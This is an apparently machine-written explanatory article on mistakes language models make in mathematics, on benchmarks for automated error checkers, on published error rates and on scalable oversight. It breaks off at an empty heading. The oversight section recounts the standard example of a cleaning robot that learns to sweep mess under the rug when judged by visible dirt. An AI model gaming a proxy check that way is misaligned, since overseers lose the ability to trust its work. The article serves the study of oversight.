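# Language model mistakes in mathematics and the case for automated error detection in oversight

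## What counts as a mistake, and what oversight means here

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment from everything before it. They have become strong at mathematics. In 2025, systems built on them reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known mathematics contest for secondary-school pupils, with proofs that human experts judged step by step (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, *Hard2Verify*, 2025). They also make mistakes, some of which are hard to see. Automated error detection uses one program, the checker, to look for mistakes in a solution written by another, the solver. People who work on AI safety care about this because they want to know how people can supervise a machine whose work they cannot judge unaided. Mathematics provides cases in which experts, with enough effort, can usually determine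 whether the machine was right.

### How a model writes a solution

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, describe the writing of a solution as a loop. The solver receives the problem and writes a first step. It then receives the problem together with that step and writes another, and so on until a step contains the final answer. A step is one unit of the written solution, usually a paragraph, that a reader can judge on its own. Nothing in the loop obliges the solver to go back, so a false line becomes part of the material from which it writes the rest. (Newer models often draft at length and catch some of their own slips before they hand over a solution. The solution they hand over still has this form.)

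A solution can be marked by its final answer or by its reasoning. A final-answer check compares the last line with a known answer and ignores everything above it. For the school problems that Uesato and colleagues used, where every answer is a whole number, a computer can do this by matching characters, with very little computation. Checking the reasoning means deciding whether each step is valid. An invalid step is a process error, whether or not the final answer is right. Uesato and colleagues measured wrong answers and wrong steps separately because an answer key is enough to reject a solution with the wrong final answer, but not one that reaches the right answer through a wrong step.

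### A worked example

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prints a solution by Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, to the problem of finding the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution below is shortened and keeps the paper's numbering, which starts from zero.

| Step | What the solver wrote | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cosine repeats every 360°. | Yes |
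| 1 | 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°. | Yes |
| 2 | Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and cos 208° = cos(−28°). | No |
| 3 | Cosine is even, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°. | Yes, taken alone |
| 4 | So n = 28. | No |

The first error is in step 2. It is easy to miss because the step begins with a true statement, that the graph of cosine is symmetric about 180°. Reflection about 180° sends θ to 360° − θ, so the solver needed the identity cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which turns 208° into 152°, the right answer. Instead it wrote cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The equivalent identity is true for sine, but cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. For example, cos 208° is about −0.88, while cos 28° is about +0.88.

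A final-answer check rejects this solution because 28 is not 152, but it doesn't show which step is wrong. Whether it catches the error also depends on the numbers in the problem. If the problem used 630° instead of 568°, step 1 would give 270°, the false identity would turn 270° into −90°, and evenness would turn that into 90°. The answer n = 90 is correct, because the cosines of 90° and 270° are both zero, so the check would accept the solution despite the same false step. Zheng and colleagues found that correct answers with errors in the steps leading to them become common as problems get harder.

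Steps 3 and 4 are hard to label. Step 3 is a true statement about cosine, and a pupil who wrote only that line would lose no marks for it. Step 4 follows from the earlier steps but is false. Zheng and colleagues consider it open to debate whether such steps are mistakes, and they ask only for the earliest error. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, also stopped labelling at the first incorrect step. Uesato and colleagues had people mark the first major mistake and then counted every step from there on as incorrect, which includes step 3. Pandit and colleagues count a step as incorrect if it contains a mistake or derives from an earlier one. By that rule step 4 is incorrect, but one could argue about step 3, because its truth doesn't depend on any earlier step. Counts of "wrong steps" from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, though positions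 of the first error are rather more so.

The works are also not perfectly comparable because they define mistakes differently. For Uesato and colleagues, a major mistake is a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. Lightman and colleagues allowed a neutral label for steps that are technically valid but subtly misleading. Zheng and colleagues count missing conditions and missing justifications as errors. Pandit and colleagues are strict about justification and give no credit for a step of the form "X follows from Y" if the solver has not properly established Y. A true statement can therefore be a process error. This makes sense for a proof, which is meant to give reasons, but much less sense for a school exercise.

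### Levels of difficulty

Five rough levels of difficulty recur in this literature. School problems are short word problems. In one from the GSM8K set, neighbours plant 18 pink plastic flamingos in a garden, take back a third, paint those white, return them, and then add 18 more pink ones. The problem is to find how many more pink flamingos than white there are. The answer is 24, but one solver counted the six painted birds as both pink and white and got 30. Competition problems, such as those in the MATH set, need some ingenuity but still end in a short answer. Olympiad problems, from the IMO and similar contests, often require a proof. University problems need material from a degree course. Research problems are ones nobody had solved before.

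The boundaries between difficulty levels are loose. Pandit and colleagues place MATH at high-school level, while Zheng and colleagues group it with competition and olympiad sets, and the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, fits both the olympiad and university levels. Checking only the final answer becomes less useful as the level rises. It works well for simple word problems, but a proof has no final answer to compare with a key. Pandit and colleagues give the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open conjecture, as the extreme case, because a solution would be a long argument and someone would have to check all of it.

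### The ProcessBench test

The cosine solution is one of 3,400 in ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues built to measure how well checkers find process errors. Given a problem P and a solution with steps s₀, …, sₙ₋₁, the checker must return the index of the earliest step that contains an error, or −1 if every step is sound. For the cosine solution, the correct output is 2.

Checkers of quite different build can take this test. A process reward model (PRM) is a model that has learned to score each step; a cut-off turns its scores into verdicts, and the first step below the cut-off is its output. A critic is a checker that explains in words what is wrong and where, and Zheng and colleagues obtained critics by giving ordinary language models an instruction to go through the solution paragraph by paragraph. (Formal proof lies outside the test. There the proof itself is in a language such as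 Lean, and a small program checks every inference. Autoformalisation, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical prose into such a language, is one way to get there.)

The solutions answer problems from four public sets, with 400 for school problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each for MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families wrote them. These models date from 2024 or before and are far weaker than current ones, so their mistakes may well be easier to spot than those of a model from 2026.

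Solvers break their text into paragraphs erratically, so Zheng and colleagues removed all the line breaks and had a model insert new ones so that each paragraph would hold one complete piece of reasoning. They dropped any solution whose final answer changed during this reformatting. The steps are therefore partly a product of editing. They then chose solutions so that half of each set had the right final answer and half had a wrong one.

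People with doctoral-level training in mathematics labeled the solutions after passing an examination. They had reference solutions but still hesitated over the harder problems. Three of them judged each solution independently. If they disagreed, a fourth joined and then a fifth, until three had given the same verdict, which for a flawed solution means identifying the same first error. If no three of the five agreed, Zheng and colleagues discarded the solution, as they did with about 30 percent overall. The remaining labels are fairly trustworthy, but Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that discarding the solutions that divided the experts may have removed the hardest ones.

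### Scoring a checker

A checker can fail in two ways. It can accept a flawed solution, which is a missed error, or reject a sound one, which is a false alarm. These terms are clearer than "false positive" and "false negative", whose meanings depend on what a paper counts as positive. Pandit and colleagues treat a sound solution as the positive case, so a missed error is a false positive. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) treats an erroneous step as the positive case, so a missed error is a false negative.

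Accuracy is a poor score for a checker. If 90 of 100 solutions are sound, a checker that accepts everything is 90% accurate but useless, because it catches none of the 10 flawed solutions. The usual F1 score has the same problem. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted solutions that are sound) and recall (the share of sound solutions that are accepted). This checker has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is about 0.95.

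Zheng and colleagues use a different formula, to which Pandit and colleagues later gave the name balanced F1. Let a be the checker's accuracy on sound solutions and b its accuracy on flawed ones. Then

balanced F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

The score is the harmonic mean of a, the share of sound solutions a checker accepts, and b, the share of flawed solutions it catches. A checker that accepts everything scores zero because b = 0, and one that rejects everything scores zero because a = 0. A checker that accepts 81 of 90 sound solutions and catches 6 of 10 flawed ones has a = 0.9 and b = 0.6. Its score is 0.72, slightly below the ordinary average of 0.75, because the harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure. Papers usually multiply the score by 100.

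Some existing checkers are close to one of the two useless extremes. Zheng and colleagues report that on the Omni-MATH problems, the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed 98.3 percent of the sound solutions but correctly located the error in only 0.9 percent of the flawed ones. Llama-3.1-8B passed 0.8 percent of the sound solutions and located the error in 32 percent of the flawed ones. Their balanced F1 scores were 1.8 and 1.6, respectively.

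The score treats a and b symmetrically, so a checker with a = 0.9 and b = 0.6 ties with one with a = 0.6 and b = 0.9, although the first misses four errors in ten and the second misses one in ten. That difference is large for anyone who relies on the checker to stop bad proofs, so it is better to see both figures. In ProcessBench, a checker also gets credit on a flawed solution only if it locates the error, according to EvalScope's *ProcessBench* page, the manual for a software tool that runs the test. A checker that returned 3 for the cosine solution would be right to reject it but would get no credit. Pandit and colleagues take 50 as the score of a random guesser, which is right for a yes-or-no verdict, but they also apply it to the search for the first error. Someone who guessed evenly among the six possible outputs for a five-step solution would score about 17, so a result below 50 on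 that task need not be worse than chance.

### Scalable oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "scalable oversight" and illustrates it with an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot's makers would train it on how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. That would take too long for every training example, so they use quicker signals, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor, and the robot may learn to sweep the mess under the rug. The problem is how to get safe behaviour when the people in charge know how to judge the work but have time to do so only rarely. In mathematics, checking the final answer is like checking for visible dirt. The thorough inspection is a mathematician reading every step, which for Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours of labour on 200 solutions.

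Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, shifted the emphasis from cost to ability. They define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs, and they want labels, rewards or critiques that stay reliable even when the systems do. Since few such systems existed, they adopted an experimental design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants and less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts check only at the end whether they succeeded. A first trial relaxed this design by using existing answer keys in place of the experts. On exam questions and timed reading questions, people who could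 chat with an unreliable assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

Later writers tend to combine the two meanings. *AI Alignment*, a survey from 2023, names both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of judging complex work as sources of the problem, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a paper from 2025, describes tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. The distinction is useful in mathematics because both problems occur there. An olympiad proof takes a specialist a long time to check and is close to impossible for most other people to check, and a method that saves the specialist time might not help a reader who cannot follow the argument. Zheng and colleagues are mainly concerned with the problem of ability when they write that scalable oversight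 calls for language models that can identify errors in their reasoning automatically.

It is less clear whether anyone practises scalable oversight in either sense. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, a paper from October 2026, finds no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such protocols in production, though this may partly reflect what laboratories choose to publish.

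## How often language models get mathematics wrong

How much checking a solver needs depends partly on how often it is wrong, and published error rates range from almost zero to more than half. Some of this variation comes from the difficulty of the problems, but much of it comes from different definitions of "error rate". The term can mean the share of problems for which the solver fails to produce a sound solution, including those where it gives up, runs out of time or gives an incomplete proof. It can also mean the share of finished solutions, presented as correct, that contain a serious mistake. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a fixed scoring method, nearly always report the first measure, although people who rely on a solver's work mostly want to know the second.

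### School and competition problems

Error rates on problems with a short answer have fallen steadily. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues' best solver gave a wrong final answer to 12.7 percent of the GSM8K word problems, compared with 16.8 percent for the best earlier result. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues' solver missed 22 percent of a sample of MATH competition problems, although it had 1,860 tries at each problem and a process reward model (PRM) picked which one to submit. Both groups measured these rates by checking final answers. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) treats both sets as saturated, meaning that models now score too near the top for the sets to distinguish good solvers from better ones.

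Models did far worse on proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested leading models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for school pupils that requires a full proof for every problem. Human experts marked each answer out of seven points, as in the contest itself. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25 percent of the points. No other model earned even 5 percent, although several did well in contests that require only a numerical answer.

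That result was soon out of date. Petrov and Dekoninck work on MathArena, a project that tests models on new contests soon after the problems become public, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. On the July 2025 IMO, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the models MathArena tested, with 31 percent of the points. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that an unreleased general-purpose model earned 35 of the 42 points, or 83 percent, that same month. A year later, *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared MathArena's USAMO results with results from its own test of university proofs. The models did substantially better on the olympiad, and the paper concludes that such contests no longer show the limits of the best models.

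The share of points a solver earns doesn't show how many of its proofs are sound, though. A solver could reach 35 points with five perfect proofs and one worthless one, as OpenAI's model did, or with six proofs that each have a small gap. The two cases are very different for someone deciding how far to trust the proofs.

### University proofs

Kong and colleagues built ProverBench, a test of 245 problems that each require a proof. Two hundred are undergraduate problems from course examinations and textbooks, and the other 45 are at the level of doctoral qualifying examinations. Solvers generally had four attempts at each problem, and the score is the average percentage of proofs that passed. The table gives the results for eight of the eleven configurations tested ("xhigh" is a setting that lets the model reason for longer).

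| Solver | Undergraduate (200 problems) | Doctoral exam (45 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 64.5 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.0 | 26.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 48.0 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.5 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 2.2 |

The best solver failed on about 35 percent of the undergraduate problems and 51 percent of the doctoral ones. Every solver did worse on the doctoral problems, by 17.2 points on average, though the gap varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview beat Qwen3.5 on the undergraduate problems but scored only about half as much on the doctoral ones.

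No person marked these proofs. Kong and colleagues trained a checker on some 2,000 proofs that experts had annotated, plus about 1,200 repaired ones. It reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight readings do. On 94 proofs that they kept out of the training, it accepted 79.4 percent of the sound ones and rejected 85.0 percent of the flawed ones, for a balanced F1 of 82.1. That is good by current standards, but it leaves room for the scores to be off by quite a lot. If p is the true share of sound proofs, a checker with those two rates accepts a share of

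0.794p + 0.150(1 − p).

This equals 0.645 when p is about 0.77, and 0.489 when p is about 0.53. On these assumptions, GPT-5.5-xhigh failed on about 23 percent of the undergraduate problems, rather than 35 percent, and on about 47 percent of the doctoral ones.

The correction is only approximate, because Kong and colleagues picked the proofs for that trial for being hard to judge, and the checker evidently does better on easier material. It accepted only 2.2 percent of gpt-oss-120b's doctoral-level proofs, whereas a checker that accepted 15 percent of all flawed proofs would have accepted at least 15 percent of them. The undergraduate figure could be wrong by about ten points, probably by understating the solver's performance.

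The choice of problems also pushes the scores down. Kong and colleagues had several strong models attempt each candidate problem and dropped those whose proofs an automatic judge kept passing. The remaining 245 come from parts of the syllabus that models already struggled with, so the table does not show that GPT-5.5 gets a third of undergraduate mathematics wrong. The doctoral set is also small, and a slightly different selection of exam questions would have noticeably changed the headline score. GPT-5.5-xhigh scored 62.1 on the 31 doctoral problems that they reused in a companion test of checkers, which implies a score of roughly 20 on the other 14. Stronger models, including OpenAI's Astra, have appeared since the test.

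Gonzalez and colleagues used human markers. Their 272 problems come from ten fields at late-undergraduate and early-graduate level, and 48 people with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours on the solutions. Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. They scored solutions from 0 to 1 and counted 0.9 or above as a pass, meaning a logically complete proof with at most small gaps in exposition. They gave full credit to a valid proof that took an unexpected route.

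Five models from 2025 attempted the problems. Gemini 3.0 Pro passed on 86.4 percent of them and GPT-5 Pro on 76.8 percent, but results varied widely by field. In ordinary differential equations, both Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on every problem. In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging finite collections, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 27.3 percent and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on 9.1 percent. GPT-5 Pro, a stronger solver, also scored lower in neighbouring fields, averaging 0.72 in discrete mathematics and 0.74 in graph theory, compared with 0.84 overall.

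Gonzalez and colleagues explain the gap by the kind of proof each field requires. A problem about differential equations can often be solved by a standard method, such as separating the variables, and a model that has seen the method many times can apply it. A problem in combinatorics may need a new object that no standard method produces, such as a counterexample or a one-to-one matching between two sets. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on small numbers. The two combinatorics percentages match 3 and 1 out of 11 (or 6 and 2 out of 22), so a few problems may account for much of the contrast. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is also an odd choice for the comparison, since DeepSeek built it to write formal proofs rather than prose. Some of the zeros also went to solvers that returned no answer. Solvers had a length limit and about half an hour per problem, and they scored 0 if they returned nothing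 after three further tries.

The field effect may also explain part of the ProverBench results. Graph theory makes up 14 of the 45 doctoral problems but only 3 of the 200 undergraduate ones. If models are weak in graph theory at any level, some of the 17-point drop comes from the subject rather than the step up to doctoral work. Kong and colleagues don't separate the two effects.

The two tests cover similar material but produced very different failure rates for similar models. Gemini 3.0 Pro failed on 13.6 percent of the problems that Gonzalez and colleagues set, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, failed on 53.5 percent of the undergraduate problems in ProverBench. The tests differ in problem selection and grading, so these figures don't show that Google's newer model is four times as error-prone. Kong and colleagues removed the problems that models found easy and used a checker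 that could reject a proof over a single doubtful reading. Gonzalez and colleagues kept a broader range of problems and used human graders who would forgive a small gap in a proof.

### Research problems

First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, consists of ten problems that mathematicians had encountered and solved in their own research. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten and published its attempts on 14 February. Six days later, the company considered at least five likely to be correct. It had initially thought the same of its attempt at problem 2, but changed its mind because of the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. Several more attempts were still under review.

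This is one of the few cases that bear on the second meaning of error rate, the share of proofs offered as correct that turn out to be wrong. OpenAI at some point thought six attempts were likely to be correct, and one of them failed within a week. Six is far too few for a percentage, but it is informative that the company's own researchers accepted the proof before outsiders found it flawed, in a field where few people can judge such an argument.

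OpenAI staff also helped the solver. They sometimes suggested that it return to a strategy that had looked promising, asked it to expand passages after experts had commented, and for some problems chose the best of a few attempts. The company says the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation. The model's raw output would presumably have contained more failures.

Mathematicians disagreed about how well the models had done. Daniel Litt told Scientific American that he had expected two or three unambiguously correct solutions from publicly available models, and thought they had delivered roughly that. Scott Armstrong of Sorbonne University said colleagues were shocked that a machine could produce any. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of the organisers, learned from the first round how difficult it can be to check the results. His team planned to hire mathematicians as anonymous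 reviewers for the second round.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results, which was more than anyone could have checked in advance. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results that it judged significant enough. The Czech broadcaster ČT24 reports in *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* that the problems came from test sets OpenAI had assembled from unsolved research questions after olympiad problems had become too easy for its models.

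OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript. OpenAI revised fourteen more at the same time, with changes ranging from updating a citation to repairing proofs and correcting statements, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A corrected statement may mean that the original theorem was false as written.

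Reports differ on who found the sign error. OpenAI says it discovered the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* also credits the company, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which relies on Scientific American, credits outside experts. Both accounts could be true if a reader reported the error and the audit then traced its effects, but the reports don't establish whether this happened. The difference matters because if the company's audit can find such errors in a day, the company could have run it before publication, and if outsiders found this one, an error in a paper that no outsider reads could remain there for a long time.

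Together, the withdrawals and revisions affect 17 of 722 manuscripts, or about 2.4 percent. This counts only manuscripts in which someone had found a reason for a change by 7 October, so it is a poor estimate of how many contain errors. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he expects people to find more. Andrew Sutherland of MIT thinks that most of the results will prove correct or fixable but that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results that have no formal proof, which are more than half of the total. A single mistake also invalidated three papers, so the manuscripts are not 722 independent trials.

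Few people have read much of the material. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts close to his specialism, number theory, and found seven of them relevant. Infobae also reports that Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts overwhelming; the guide to the collection is about 40 pages long. Even specialists struggle to understand some of the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it out. Readers don't report errors in papers they gave up on, so for now the number of known errors depends heavily on which papers people manage to read.

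There is little record of what happened after the first week. Dan Roberts, a research lead at OpenAI, promised that the company would keep adding corrections as it found them. In late November, Infobae was still reporting the same three withdrawals. Citing an article in The Conversation, it also said that some of the other corrections had dealt with faults that invalidated a paper's conclusions. OpenAI's own description was less harsh.

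On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework beneath much of particle physics, but it did not publish the proof. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a committee of five physicists has the 1,147-page proof and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. This is more cautious than publishing first, but for now nobody outside the committee can check the proof for mistakes.

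### Why no single error rate exists

The October release alone yields two very different failure rates, 91 percent and 2.4 percent. The first assumes that each of the 372 families answers one of the 4,000 problems, which means the model produced a publishable result about 9 percent of the time. It counts every problem without a published paper as a failure, although OpenAI may have left out correct results that it thought minor. The second is the share of the 722 manuscripts that needed withdrawal or repair, which was 17. It leaves out every problem on which the model made no progress, and it assumes that the other 705 manuscripts are fine.

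OpenAI has not shown how its model failed on the problems it did not solve, which the company says number in the thousands. If the model reported after three hours that it had found no proof, it misled no one, but if it gave a confident, false proof, it made the kind of mistake that oversight has to catch. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems, arguing that open science works that way. The company did release statistics on the number of problems attempted, International Business Times reports, but it did not publish the prompts. Several mathematicians suspect that the model set some of the questions for itself, and OpenAI has not commented on this. If they are right, the 4,000 problems are not a sample of what mathematicians want to know, and a success rate over them would be hard to interpret even with complete records.

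OpenAI had published its successes in the same way before, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a post from August 2026 that presents what the company calls a selection of results. OpenAI put the cost of each at under $2,000. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog on language models, noted the same day that OpenAI had not said how many other problems had cost as much and yielded nothing (Willison, 2026). OpenAI could have made the same announcement whether it got ten correct proofs from twelve attempts or from a thousand.

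Academic benchmarks have the opposite bias, because a test that every model passes is of little use to its builders. Kong and colleagues deliberately removed easy problems, and others retire whole problem sets once scores approach the maximum. New benchmarks therefore tend to make solvers look less reliable than they are, while company announcements tend to make them look more reliable. Neither source draws problems at random from the mathematics people ask models to do. Estimating the error rate in ordinary use would require such a sample and people to check the proofs in it.

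Measured error rates also depend on how many attempts a model gets and how they are scored. Lightman and colleagues submitted the best of 1,860 solutions and OpenAI the best of a few, while Kong and colleagues averaged over attempts. A solver that proves a theorem one time in ten has a 90 percent failure rate when attempts are averaged, but it may be nearly perfect when the best of 1,860 is submitted, provided that something can tell correct attempts from incorrect ones.

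Finally, the answer keys also contain mistakes. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from Epoch AI, a research institute, with answers that a computer can check. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version, in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after addressing errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50 at its launch in July 2025. Some of the errors may be badly worded questions rather than wrong answers, but 42 percent is surprisingly high for a test that specialists wrote and that laboratories had been citing as a measure of progress.

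Suppose that the answer key for a set of 100 problems has 10 wrong answers. A solver that never errs will score 90. One that errs on a tenth of the problems, independently of where the key is wrong, will score about 81, so its measured error rate is about 19%, nearly twice the true 10%. As solvers improve, they make fewer mistakes but the key's errors remain, so on a saturated set most of the remaining measured errors could be mistakes in the key. A faulty key can also hide a solver's mistakes, because a solver that makes the same mistake as the key's author gets credit for a wrong answer.

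Tests that ask for proofs can also contain errors in their reference solutions, which markers often work from. Kong and colleagues had experts with doctoral-level training check and, where necessary, revise theirs before using them to judge any model. Most of the 722 manuscripts had no reference solution because the problems were open, so a reader who suspects an error has to determine whether there is one from the paper alone.

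## The kinds of mistakes and how they arise

A reader who suspects an error in a proof needs some idea of what to look for, because repeating the arithmetic can reveal a wrong sum but not a misread problem. Papers sort model errors into anywhere from four to 21 classes. Most of these fit into five broader kinds: misreading the problem, relying on a false or misapplied theorem, making a calculation error, drawing an invalid inference, and leaving out a case or a justification.

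### Five kinds of mistake

Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, give an example of misreading. A friend has at least 200 eggs, and one egg is left over whether they go into boxes of 12 or 13. The problem asks for the smallest possible number. Since 12 and 13 have no common factor, the number must be one more than a multiple of 156. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, answered 157. The algebra is correct, but 157 is less than 200, and the right answer is 313.

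The cosine solution in ProcessBench relied on a false theorem, cos θ = cos(180° − θ). A solver can also go wrong by applying a true theorem without checking its conditions. For example, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives x + 1/x ≥ 2 for positive x, but a solver that applies it to every nonzero x is wrong at x = −1, where the sum is −2. A simpler mistake is a calculation slip, such as expanding (x − 3)² as x² − 6x − 9, where the method is right but the last term has the wrong sign.

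An invalid inference starts from true statements and draws a conclusion that doesn't follow. The experts who annotated proofs for Kong and colleagues found one in an attempted proof that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves around a given area. The solver showed that only a circle meets a condition that any shortest curve must meet, then concluded that the circle is the shortest without showing that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest positive whole number, because every other whole number n is smaller than n², which leaves 1 as the only candidate.

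Missed cases often come from dividing by an expression that can be zero. A solver that divides both sides of x² = 5x by x gets x = 5 and loses the solution x = 0.

The boundaries between these kinds are loose. A shortest curve does exist, so one could say the circle proof lacks a justification rather than making an invalid inference. Zheng and colleagues gave the ProcessBench annotators four classes of error to watch for, but didn't ask them to record the class because they considered such sorting intractable. ProcessBench therefore has no counts by class. Yoshida and colleagues did sort the errors in their data by hand, and the table shows roughly how the two schemes correspond to the five kinds.

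| Kind of mistake | ProcessBench class | Classes in Yoshida and colleagues (number of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the problem | Conceptual | Problem understanding (185) |
| False or misapplied theorem | Mathematical or conceptual | Concept knowledge (32), inappropriate theorem (77), misapplied formula (14) |
| Calculation slip | Mathematical | Arithmetic and algebra (135) |
| Invalid inference | Logical | Remaining logical errors (139) |
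| Missing case or justification | Completeness | No separate class |

The numbers come from 583 problems in the MATH test set on which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gave a wrong final answer. Yoshida and colleagues defined 21 classes of error under five headings. Their heading for logical and reasoning errors has 230 cases, including the misapplied theorems and formulas that the table lists separately. The remaining 139 are a mix that includes 57 false implications and 38 cases in which the model derived several candidate answers and picked the wrong one. The fifth heading, "others", has 52 cases, and in 37 of them the model reached the right conclusion but gave a different value as its answer. The counts add up to 634 because some solutions fall into more than one class.

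The model seems to have been better at recalling theorems than at applying them. It recalled a theorem or formula incorrectly in 19 cases, but in 77 it applied a theorem whose conditions weren't met or mishandled the conclusion. These 77 cases form the largest of the 21 classes. Misread diagrams and tables came second, with 69 cases. That class may be partly an artefact, since MATH supplies its diagrams as drawing code and this model reads only text. In another 15 cases, the answer key was wrong or the model's answer was acceptable.

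The sample also has a blind spot. It contains only wrong final answers, so a solution that skipped a case and still got the right number could not be in it, which may be why the scheme has no class for missing justifications. The model dates from 2024, and the mix of errors in a current one could be quite different. (An older scheme by Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, has nine types, but GPT-4 planted those errors on request, 200 of each, so the data can't show how often each type occurs naturally.)

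Yoshida and colleagues also tested whether reminders help by adding five questions to the instructions, such as whether the solver had used every condition in the problem and checked the requirements of each theorem. They tried this on 4,300 problems from the same MATH test set, including some of the 583 they had analysed. The average number of wrong answers fell from 1,111 to 1,079 for the same Llama model and from 692 to 443 for Qwen3-32B. They suggest that models of similar size share these weaknesses, but the evidence is indirect. They didn't classify the errors that remained, and some of the gain may come from how the models wrote their answers, because the researchers marked equivalent answers wrong if they didn't exactly match the key.

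### Fallacies in olympiad proofs

Proofs leave more room for mistakes that don't produce a wrong number. For *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues had seven people examine solutions to 455 problems from the IMO shortlists of 2009 to 2023, the lists of candidate problems for the contest. Each evaluator was a former national olympiad medallist or had, or was working towards, a relevant doctorate. The solutions came from five reasoning models from 2024 and early 2025. The best model produced a fully correct solution only 3.8 percent of the time, and six fallacies kept recurring in the solutions.

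Proof by example means concluding that a general claim is true after checking only a few cases. A standard warning against it is n² + n + 41, which is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39 but equals 41² when n = 40. Solution by trial and error is similar, except that the solver is looking for an answer rather than proving a claim. Mahdavi and colleagues illustrate it with the problem of finding all functions that satisfy f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y). The model's solution notes that f(x) = kx works but doesn't show that no other function does. The other four mistakes are inventing wrong facts, such as theorems that don't exist; proposing a method without showing that it works; assuming the conclusion; and making calculation errors serious enough to undermine the result.

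Invented facts were the most common fallacy in four of the five models and the second most common in the fifth. Unverified proposals ranked second overall. Solutions to problems with a final answer, where a good guess can succeed, more often relied on trial and error or proof by example, while pure proofs more often contained invented facts and unverified proposals. Geometry had relatively more invented facts, and algebra had more trial and error.

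These models are obsolete, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current ones, but other work has found similar faults. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) identifies flawed logic as the most common error on that year's USA olympiad and reports that o3-mini, an OpenAI model, frequently skipped essential steps by calling them trivial. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes attempts at the First Proof research questions that contained fabricated citations or "premise smuggling", in which a proof relies on an assumption that the problem doesn't grant. Its own experiment used eight proofs on three questions, which is enough to show that such faults occur but far too few to estimate how often.

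### How the mix changes with ability

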